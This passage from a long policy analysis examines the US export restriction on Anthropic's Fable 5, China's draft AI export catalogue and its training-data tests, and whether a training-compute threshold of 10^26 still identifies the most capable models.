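The deemed-export rules, which cover foreign nationals inside the United States, raised the same problem. They apply only to a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the government might cite the risk of distillation in response. But the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same logic, the possibility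 of distillation would not turn ordinary use of a model into a release.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought it plausible that the department had authority over at least some outputs. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, which might include instructions for a cyberattack. That theory better supports restricting particular dangerous answers than banning every foreign user, since most of them want help with ordinary work. To defend the wider ban, the department would have had to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers.

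The restriction also went well beyond the countries that the military-intelligence provision names. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials factual grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for using that provision to require licences for every foreign person worldwide.

Lutnick may not have meant to restrict API access. He described the export as "sending or taking" the model out of the country, and it is unclear whether this includes remote use, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the policy institute IAPS. If it does not, Anthropic could have kept serving foreign customers as long as the weights did not leave the country. But Anthropic faced criminal penalties and a 90-minute deadline, so it had little reason to test that reading. ECCN 4E091, which BIS was not enforcing, would not have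 restricted API access.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering a bill that would let BIS license remote access to controlled items as well as their export. The House passed the bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*). Its sponsors were mainly concerned about Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in foreign data centres, but IAPS notes that the House text appears to cover finished software used over a network, which would include AI models.

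The Senate version is much narrower. It applies when people or companies connected with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea use rented computing infrastructure to access items on the control list. Even if it had been law in June, it would not have authorised a ban on a Canadian using Fable 5, because it would have covered neither the user nor the service. IAPS wants the Senate to add managed platforms on which customers train models. It also sees a case for covering finished software, if Congress limits how BIS may restrict access to models.

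Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this authority, since Congress would have little need to grant a power the agency already had. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about what existing law allows. The Senate had not passed either version by mid-November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), and both will lapse when the current Congress ends unless it acts first.

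### Legion LegalTech v. United States

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, filed a lawsuit in the federal district court in Washington, DC, that might have settled the matter sooner. Legion was building Fable 5 into its product, and its developers in Canada had lost access to the model. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act and that no export classification covered access to a cloud-hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It asked the court to cancel the directive and forbid its enforcement.

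Legion dropped the suit in July, after access returned. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Anthropic negotiated instead of suing over the letter. As a result, no court has decided whether access to a model is an export, and BIS could make the same claim again.

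### Speed and its price

The government's first argument was that the matter was urgent. David Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown how to turn Fable 5 into something close to a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. On his account, the letter was a last resort. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee on 14 July that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model. He also said that an is-informed letter, unlike a licence application, does not need review by other departments.

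BIS can also use a letter to respond to problems that a compute threshold cannot account for, such as a newly discovered weakness in a model's safeguards. It acted three days after the release and lifted the restriction once Anthropic had changed the safeguards. Neither step required a new law or an estimate of training compute. But this worked only because Anthropic had not published the weights.

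Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the danger, describing the flaws that the model found as minor and previously known. In later tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. If Anthropic is right, the restriction failed NTIA's marginal-risk test, because attackers already had an equivalent tool.

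Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion. The government could also reasonably worry about what a better technique might unlock, since the underlying model was the company's most capable at hacking. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because the department has not published its evaluation or said what level of ability it considered too dangerous.

On 18 June two Republican and two Democratic members of the House asked for this information in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had tested rival models against the same standard, what would make it lift the restriction, and whether it had followed the statute's requirements for consulting other agencies and notifying the public. Without a stated standard, nobody could rule out that politics had influenced the choice of target.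 Anthropic was in court with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

Nationality was also a poor indicator of who was dangerous, since the letter required a licence for a Canadian programmer but not for an American criminal. The restriction on foreign staff could have kept Anthropic's own researchers from repairing the safeguards. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that such powerful models need regulation and credited the administration with recognising this. But he called its approach reactive and chaotic, and pointed out that Canadians had lost access to the models while loopholes still let advanced chips reach China.

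Foreign governments noticed how easily Washington could cut them off. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron of France warned that this ability to cut off access would harm American AI companies as well as their customers. The Congressional Research Service later found that the shutdown had renewed other countries' efforts to rely less on American AI, according to MeriTalk (2026).

### Voluntary reviews and the September accord

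Since June the administration has relied on companies to cooperate and kept export controls in reserve. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the June order. McGuire concluded that the voluntary system was in practice mandatory.

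The administration kept the framework for these reviews confidential. In September, 28 organisations from across the political spectrum asked the president to publish the standards and procedures. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warns that rules known only to the largest companies put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to:

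- monitor their models during training and use, especially for risks involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and prevent them from breaking into computer systems;
- have an internal team check that these controls work;
- hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them as well;
- give an independent committee of the board responsibility for overseeing the results.

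Trump called the commitments "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, but they create no legal duties. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. Each company can choose its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method.

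The government has published no test that developers could use to determine when a model is too capable to release or export. The NSA's benchmark is classified. Anthropic is developing a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating ways around a model's safeguards, and has published an outline of it. The scale rates a technique by how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. This could help officials judge a report like Amazon's, but it does not limit how capable a model may be.

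Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical criteria under 0Y521, a temporary category for newly controlled items, so that every developer would know what requires a licence. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a different solution, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would explicitly authorize the government to order a model shut down, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Lieu had also signed the House letter asking what standard the Commerce Department had applied to Anthropic.

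## Limits based on training data, and China's draft export rules

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 only after Anthropic had finished and released it. A rule based on training data could apply earlier, because developers choose most of their data before training starts. Such a rule could limit how much data a model learns from or target certain data, such as the genomes of dangerous viruses or records that a government considers sensitive. China's draft export rules of October 2026 would ban the export of some models and require a licence for others because of the data used to train them.

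### Why the data might matter

Training data affects what a model can do, which is one reason to look at it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed documents on dangerous biology from the training text of language models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models performed much worse than unfiltered ones on that subject but about as well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted later attempts to train them on the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

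The other reason is secrecy, because language models memorise some of the text they learn from. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to repeat parts of its training data word for word, including names and phone numbers. A government that forbids a company from sending confidential records abroad may therefore object if the company sends weights trained on those records.

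Neither reason depends much on a model's size. A small model trained on virus genomes may be more dangerous than a much larger one trained on novels, but a compute threshold would cover only the larger one.

### Counting tokens

The EU's AI Act treats the amount of data as one sign of a model's abilities. Annex XIII lists the criteria the European Commission considers when deciding whether to designate a model as having systemic risk. One is the quality or size of the dataset, "for example measured through tokens", though the annex gives no figure for tokens. The others include the number of weights, the training compute, test results and the number of users.

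No AI law appears to use a token count as its only trigger, and one that did would not reliably separate less capable models from more capable ones. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly as many as the version with 405 billion weights. A limit of 10 trillion tokens would cover both, although the smaller model took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of the larger model's compute, and is much less capable.

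Tokens are also an inconsistent unit. A token averages about four characters in English text, while in some genetic models each letter of DNA is a token. A developer that removes duplicates and junk from its training data ends up with fewer tokens and often a better model. Training compute already depends on the number of tokens, so a separate token limit would add little.

### Models trained on biological sequences

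Executive Order 14110 included a reporting threshold based on both compute and the type of training data. Companies had to report a model trained with more than 10^23 operations if its training data was mainly biological sequences, such as those of DNA or proteins. This threshold was a thousandth of the general one. Biological models are much smaller than general-purpose models, and one that designs proteins or genomes could be dangerous even without general language ability.

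At least one model, xTrimoPGLM, had passed the threshold before the order was issued. Researchers in China described this protein model, which has 100 billion weights, in July 2023. The table compares it with two later models.

| Model | Developer and date | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the 10^23 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM | BioMap and Tsinghua University, 2023 | 6 × 10^23 | 6 |
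| ESM3 | EvolutionaryScale, June 2024 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 11 |
| Evo 2 | Arc Institute and partners, February 2025 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 |

The figure for Evo 2 is calculated from its 40 billion weights and 9.3 trillion tokens of DNA. Evo 2 appeared a month after President Trump revoked the order, so the threshold never applied to it. BIS had already left the biological threshold out of its draft reporting rule of September 2024.

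The order did not define "primarily", so a developer that mixed genetic sequences with an equal amount of ordinary text might have avoided the lower threshold. The order also treated all sequences alike, so a model trained on plant genomes counted the same as one trained on influenza viruses.

Evo 2's developers published the model's weights but excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells from its training data. James Black and colleagues (2025) then fine-tuned a version of Evo 2 on the sequences of 110 viruses that infect humans. The fine-tuned model was better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen, and somewhat better than chance at recognising variants of the Covid-19 virus that escape the immune system. That ability is modest, but it shows that filtering an open-weight model's training data gives limited protection if the missing data is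 easy to get elsewhere.

Some researchers therefore want to control the data itself. In a 2026 paper in *Science*, Jassi Pannu, Doni Bloomfield and colleagues proposed "Biosecurity Data Levels", modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Most biological data would stay open. The strictest controls would apply to new data linking a pathogen's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. Approved researchers could use this data in secure computing environments. The controls would apply to anyone who holds the data and would work for models of any size, but they could do little about data that is already public.

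### China's export catalogue

China's draft focuses more on state secrets and technology that gives the country an advantage than on biology. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published it on 16 October 2026 as Announcement No. 48 (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理*). It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power, to the catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports that China has kept since 2001.

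The first part of the catalogue lists technologies that companies may not export, and the second lists those they need a licence to export, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), an English translation. China has used the catalogue this way before. In 2020 it added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). In July 2025 it added methods for making batteries.

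Six of the new AI entries are bans and 17 are licence requirements. Two of the entries concern the data used to train large models, and another covers the core technology of the largest or best models. The law firm Akin's summary, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), shows how much else the draft covers:

- It would ban exports of AI technology for writing malicious code and hiding it from detection, if the technology could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It would also ban exports of high-performance agents used in those settings, and of certain systems for checking whether media is genuine.
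- It would require licences for several other agent technologies, AI tools that find software flaws, some chip designs, voiceprint recognition, translation of Chinese and minority languages, and technology for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. Most of these entries apply only above a stated level of performance.

### Core data and important data

China's 2021 Data Security Law classifies data by the harm that a leak or misuse could cause. Important data is information that might endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if it leaked. Core data, a smaller class with stricter protection, concerns national security, the foundations of the economy and major public interests.

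The draft would ban the export of large models that are trained on core data and provide services, and require a licence for those trained on important data. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal points out in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that the data need not leave China for these entries to apply. A company that keeps all its data in Shanghai and sends only the weights to Singapore would still have to check what data the model was trained on. Chinese law already restricts sending the data abroad, so the draft would add a control on what companies make from it.

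The licence requirement for important data has two exceptions. It does not apply if the data is lawfully available to the public. It also does not apply if the model meets all of the following conditions:

- important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the data used;
- it has not substantially improved the model's ability to help develop core technologies in the field concerned;
- the developer has taken the necessary security measures;
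- the model does not reproduce the important data in its output.

There is no such allowance for core data. A model that qualifies for an exception may still need a licence under a different entry, for example because of its size.

### Checking the 0.1% limit

In a training set of 20 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 20 billion tokens. English text usually has about three-quarters of a word per token, so that is about 15 billion words, or 150,000 books of 100,000 words each. A developer could fit an industry's most sensitive technical records into that much text, so the other conditions matter at least as much as the percentage.

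The percentage also depends on how officials count. Suppose a developer uses 10 billion tokens of important data four times during training, which is common for valuable text, and the rest of its data once. The table compares two ways of counting this case and shows what happens when a developer with more important data adds ordinary text.

| Case | Important data (tokens) | Total (tokens) | Share | Within 0.1%? |
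|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, used once | 20 billion | 20 trillion | 0.1% | Yes |
| 10 billion tokens used four times, counting each text once | 10 billion | 19.97 trillion | 0.05% | Yes |
| The same data, counting every use | 40 billion | 20 trillion | 0.2% | No |
| 30 billion tokens, used once | 30 billion | 20 trillion | 0.15% | No |
| The same 30 billion after the developer adds 10 trillion ordinary tokens | 30 billion | 30 trillion | 0.1% | Yes |

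In the last case the model has learned from as much important data as before. A percentage limit rewards developers for diluting important data with other data, and it is easiest to meet for those with the largest training sets, whose models are usually the most capable. A percentage is also a poor measure of how much the data influences the model. A company might fine-tune a finished model on one billion tokens of important data, which would be only 0.005% of the 20 trillion but could shape the model's behaviour in that field more than the rest of its training.

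To check a developer's figure, an inspector would have to know:

- which records are important data, and which of those the public can lawfully obtain;
- whether to measure the share in tokens, bytes or documents;
- how often the developer used each record, and at which stage of training;
- whether text that another model wrote from important data also counts;
- what data went into any existing model that the developer built on.

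The inspector could not answer these questions by examining the weights. Michael Duan and colleagues (2024) tested methods for detecting whether a given text was in a language model's training data, and found that most did little better than guessing. The inspector would therefore need the developer's records and access to the sensitive data itself. Outsiders can check an estimate of training compute more easily.

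The remaining conditions require judgement. The best test of whether important data had substantially improved a model would be to train a second version without that data and compare the two, but this would be prohibitively expensive for a large model. Testing whether a model reproduces the data is cheaper but inconclusive, since the model may repeat a passage in response to a prompt that nobody tried.

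### Compute, size and rank

A separate entry covers the core technology of leading large models, whatever data they learned from. It would require a licence to export the weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, or methods for faster training and use. The entry applies if the model meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
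- it has at least 2 trillion weights;
- it is among the world's top ten when the company exports it.

The Straits Times says the size and rank tests apply to models trained on important data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal and Akin both list the data test separately. That reading would make the rule much broader, because a model with 2 trillion weights would need a licence even if it was trained only on public web pages.

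The compute figure matches the one in the US rule that BIS was about to remove, and MOFCOM said it had drawn on international practice. The threshold would not yet cover any Chinese model. ChinaTalk (2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

The limit on weights matters more. According to ChinaTalk, four Chinese models exceeded it in October 2026: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The last name indicates a mixture of experts with 2.4 trillion weights, of which 95 billion are active for each token. To reach 10^26 operations, Alibaba would have had to train it on

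10^26 ÷ (6 × 95 billion) ≈ 175 trillion tokens

or about 11 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Chinese developers have relatively few advanced chips and favour this design because it saves compute, so a threshold that counted only operations would miss their largest models. Models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi and Meituan have close to a trillion weights or more, and their successors may well pass 2 trillion. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with between 5 trillion and 10 trillion.

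However, a developer can get below a limit on weights fairly easily by building a model with 1.9 trillion weights. Its ranking is harder to control. The draft's explanatory note refers to rankings by major testing organisations and industrial platforms, in China or abroad, on overall performance, specialised tasks, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency "or others". It names no official ranking, and ChinaTalk notes that existing rankings often disagree. A single top-ten place on a narrow measure might be enough to meet the test.

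The top-ten test never goes out of date as a fixed number does, because ten models always meet it. The same weights could need a licence in March but not in June if rivals released better models in between. A company could not know before training whether the rule would apply, and would have to check again before each export. MOFCOM also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, which would adjust the other two tests more slowly.

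### What counts as an export

MOFCOM told reporters how the rules would apply to different ways of doing business abroad, in answers reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). This would depend mainly on whether restricted technology moves out of China.

| What the Chinese company does with a model in the licensed category | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Serves foreign users through an API, app or website | Outside the rule |
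| Puts a lightweight version on phones or computers abroad | Outside the rule |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Export, but eligible for an automatic licence |
| Gives the weights to a foreign customer to run | Export, ordinary licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Export, but eligible for an automatic licence |
| Shares weights that are already public | Outside the rule |

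The treatment of APIs is the opposite of what Anthropic faced under the US export letter in June. etnet's *《中國要聞》服務貿易發展「十五五」規劃發布* reports that a late-November plan for trade in services, from MOFCOM and other departments, also encourages companies to sell AI services abroad while preventing technology leaks. Selling access this way keeps foreign customers dependent on their Chinese providers.

Some of these boundaries are unclear. MOFCOM has not defined "lightweight version", and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to rely on the label. MOFCOM's answer on APIs covers only models in the licensed category. The ban refers to models that provide services after training on core data, so it is uncertain whether a company could offer such a model to foreigners even from a server in China.

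### Open-source release

The exemption for published technology protects people who have already downloaded Chinese models. Kimi K3's weights are public, so anyone may keep sharing them, but Moonshot would need a licence to send a foreign partner the model's unpublished training code.

The first release of a new model is different, because the weights are not public until the developer publishes them. The American rule of January 2025 let companies publish weights of any size without permission, while the Chinese draft would require a developer to get a licence first if its model met one of the tests. MOFCOM promises that this licence will be automatic and that companies can export almost as soon as they file. Ordinary technology licences take much longer, since officials have 30 working days to review the technology and another 15 after the company signs a contract.

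Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, says it is not clear what immediate clearance would mean in practice. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Colville thinks the new requirements could delay or prevent Chinese developers' work with global cloud companies to offer their best open models. Automatic licences are available only for technologies in the licensed category, so a developer could not use one to publish a model trained on core data.

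*China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, argues that the legal requirement for a licence matters more than the promise of automatic approval, because the government could later make licences slower or harder to get without creating a new system. The article also questions whether safety is the main purpose, since technology for sharing work between different makes of chip carries no obvious risk of misuse but helps Chinese companies cope with American chip controls.

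Chinese officials and academics are open about the economic purpose of the controls. MOFCOM gives misuse against critical infrastructure as its main reason for the AI entries, but Cui Fan, a professor of trade quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), says that updating the catalogue also helps stop others from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that in talks earlier in 2026, MOFCOM asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (now Z.ai) about limiting transfers of key training data and discussed how to keep Western companies from acquiring promising start-ups.

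### The registration duty already in force

The licences and bans are only proposals, but one part of the announcement took effect at once. Since 16 October 2026, companies have had to register with MOFCOM before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and the duty will last until the revised catalogue takes effect. It includes exports that had begun but were not complete on that day. A company must register before it:

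- transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad;
- licenses technology in China for use abroad;
- lets a foreign party become the owner or actual controller of technology in China;
- does anything else that MOFCOM specifies in a notice.

The company reports who will receive the technology, where it is going, what it is for and how much the deal is worth. Registration gives the government a record of who is sending which models abroad before it decides what to license, but it does not require the company to ask for permission. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a registration requirement.

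The rule on foreign control can apply even if no file crosses a border. ChinaTalk links the rule to Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the final catalogue, a similar sale could need an export licence.

It is less clear whether a developer must register before publishing weights. Publication does not transfer ownership, though an open licence lets people abroad use the technology. The registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. Companies have to decide for themselves whether they must register.

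### How developers have responded

Before the comment period ended, ChinaTalk pointed out that the exemption for published technology gave companies a reason to release large models early. Since then, the clearest changes have been toward withholding weights or reducing models' abilities before release. Ding and Anderson reported on 17 November that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it that month, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

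Reducing those abilities could help keep a model clear of the proposed ban on technology for malicious code, but the draft may not be the only reason to do so. In October researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, has said models will soon be good enough at hacking and biology to do real harm. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the model's weights in August, two months before the draft appeared. Alibaba also has a commercial reason to keep its best model closed.

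Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, thinks removing material on cyberattacks from training data is a good compromise between cost and effectiveness, though not a complete solution. China's draft export rules would not require this removal. Their data provisions protect Chinese records from exposure, while their hacking provisions apply to a technology's capabilities.

Comments closed on 15 November 2026. The ministries have set no date for a final text and do not appear to have published one by early December. The previous revision took just over six months, from a draft in January 2025 to the final catalogue in July. If this one takes as long, the registration duty will remain in force until about April 2027.

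## Does training compute still show which models are most capable?

China's draft would also sort models by size and ranking, but most American measures use only a threshold of 10^26 operations. A compute threshold works only if models below it are less capable than those above it. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published data that cast doubt on whether this is true.

### Scaling laws and Hooker's objection

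The link between compute and ability rests largely on experiments that Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published in 2020. They trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, the average error in predicting the next token. When they balanced the size of the model against the amount of text, the loss followed a simple curve:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much training compute lowers a model's loss by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). This relationship was regular enough for developers to predict a large model's loss before paying to train it.

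However, the curve describes models trained with the same methods, while a law has to compare models from different companies and years. Heim and Koessler think compute is a good enough indicator of loss, ability and risk to serve as a first filter.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, disagreed in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples was Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a model released about seven months earlier with more than 20 times as many weights. The gap in compute was smaller because Meta trained Llama on much more text. By the 6ND formula, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 operations, roughly a fifth of Falcon's 3.8 × 10^24. Hooker also objected that thresholds ignore improvements made after training, such as better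 ways of running a model.

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, add that some dangerous systems aren't large language models. The Ukrainian military uses models with only millions of weights on small, cheap computers. A Chinese dataset called Zhousidun is designed to train software to find radar and missile components in pictures of American and allied destroyers. No plausible compute threshold would cover such systems, although thresholds for general-purpose models were never meant to cover them.

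Hooker compares newer models with older ones, which shows that a compute threshold needs updating, as Heim and Koessler accept. But defenders of thresholds can reasonably reply that a regulator mainly wants to catch the first models to reach a new level of ability, and those might still be the ones trained with the most compute. Leading models that fell below the threshold in the year of their release would be much stronger evidence against it.

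### Leading models trained below 10^26

Anthropic provided such evidence on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 experiments and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

McCandlish, also now at Anthropic, said that much of the recent gain in ability had come from better algorithms and not only from more compute, though compute remained an important foundation for AI research and development. He said a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs can miss capable models, and that relying on it alone had left the July break-in at Hugging Face outside regulation. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic has since June recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large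 developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

If BIS had enforced its export licence requirement, most of the year's new Claude models would not have needed a licence, unless the special count for synthetic data had raised their compute totals above the threshold. Laws that regulate companies are less affected by this problem, because one large model is enough to bring a developer under them.

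The word "most" means the threshold could still work for the very top models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports McCandlish's clarification that the totals include post-training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have taken more than 10^26 operations. He guesses that some of the smaller Opus models took fewer. Anthropic hasn't published a total for each model, so outsiders can't check.

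Kaplan published a comparison of models' pretraining loss with their capability, as measured by a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Developers measure pretraining loss before post-training, and a lower loss means better prediction. The table gives his figures for OpenAI's models, as IT之家 reported them.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
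|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss, meaning it predicted text best, but o3 scored 12 points higher. A rule against training any model to a loss below 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

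These figures are direct evidence against using loss to measure capability, but only indirect evidence against using compute. A full count of training compute includes the later training that made o3 strong, and OpenAI hasn't published o3's total. But there is other evidence that ranking models by compute can put a less capable model first. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5, although the research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for it, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch's researchers attributed this partly to a shortage of chips and expected pretraining compute to grow again with GPT-6.

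### What 10^26 operations buy three years later

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. In other words, a developer needs about a sixth as much compute each year to reach the same level of ability. About 3.1 years passed between Executive Order 14110, in October 2023, and early December 2026. At that rate, the compute needed to match a model trained with 10^26 operations in October 2023 would have fallen to:

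10^26 ÷ 6^3.1 ≈ 10^26 ÷ 258 ≈ 3.9 × 10^23

This is about half of what Meta used for its smallest Llama 3.1 model. Conversely, 10^26 operations in December 2026 would produce a model as capable as one trained with 2.6 × 10^28 operations when President Biden signed the order.

The calculation assumes that the rate stayed constant, including in the year after Ho and colleagues published their estimate. It also assumes that efficiency improves equally for large and small models, that the developer knows the best methods, and that benchmarks measure the abilities a regulator cares about. If some methods help mainly large models, 3.9 × 10^23 is too low.

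The result depends heavily on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier study led by Ho, found that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Total gain over 3.1 years | Equivalent of 10^26 operations in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
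| 2.8-fold | 25-fold | 4 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | 258-fold | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 10-fold (illustration) | 1,260-fold | 7.9 × 10^22 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a threshold would now have to be below the EU's 10^25 operations to cover the same level of capability as in 2023.

Evidence from inside Anthropic also suggests that compute is not the main cause of recent gains. The evaluation group METR studied the company's internal data for about 11 weeks and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason. METR warned that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks that a program can grade.

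Whether regulators should lower their thresholds as models need less compute to reach a given capability is a separate question, and recommendations differ. Anthropic wants a lower American threshold, but Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's to 10^26, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

### How models improve without crossing the line

Developers have several ways to get more capability from less training compute. They use these methods mainly to save money, but the methods undermine a compute threshold just as deliberate attempts to avoid the law would.

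Reinforcement learning is the most important recent method of getting more capability from the same amount of training compute. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. Most legal definitions of training compute include this step. But if an operation of reinforcement learning improves a model more than an operation of pretraining, a developer can build a stronger model with the same total compute. Reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning, first appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since then. The best score among non-reasoning models has risen by 6 points a year.

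A model can also do more work on each question after training has finished, by reasoning at length or trying several answers. Suppose it solves a hard problem in 5% of attempts and the user can recognise a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is:

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

A model can become more capable by using more compute on each answer, without any change to its weights or training compute. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers once might take only 10^24 in a model that uses much more compute on each answer. The user pays for this extra compute, so the developer may not know about it, especially if the weights are open.

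Distillation moves ability from a large model to a smaller one. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* quotes a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic trained a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and never released it. Anthropic reportedly used it to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help judge that model's answers. Small models are much cheaper to run, and Anthropic charged $15 for a million tokens of Sonnet's output, compared with $75 for its older Opus model. A threshold that applies only to released models would miss the large model in such a case, and might miss the small one too.

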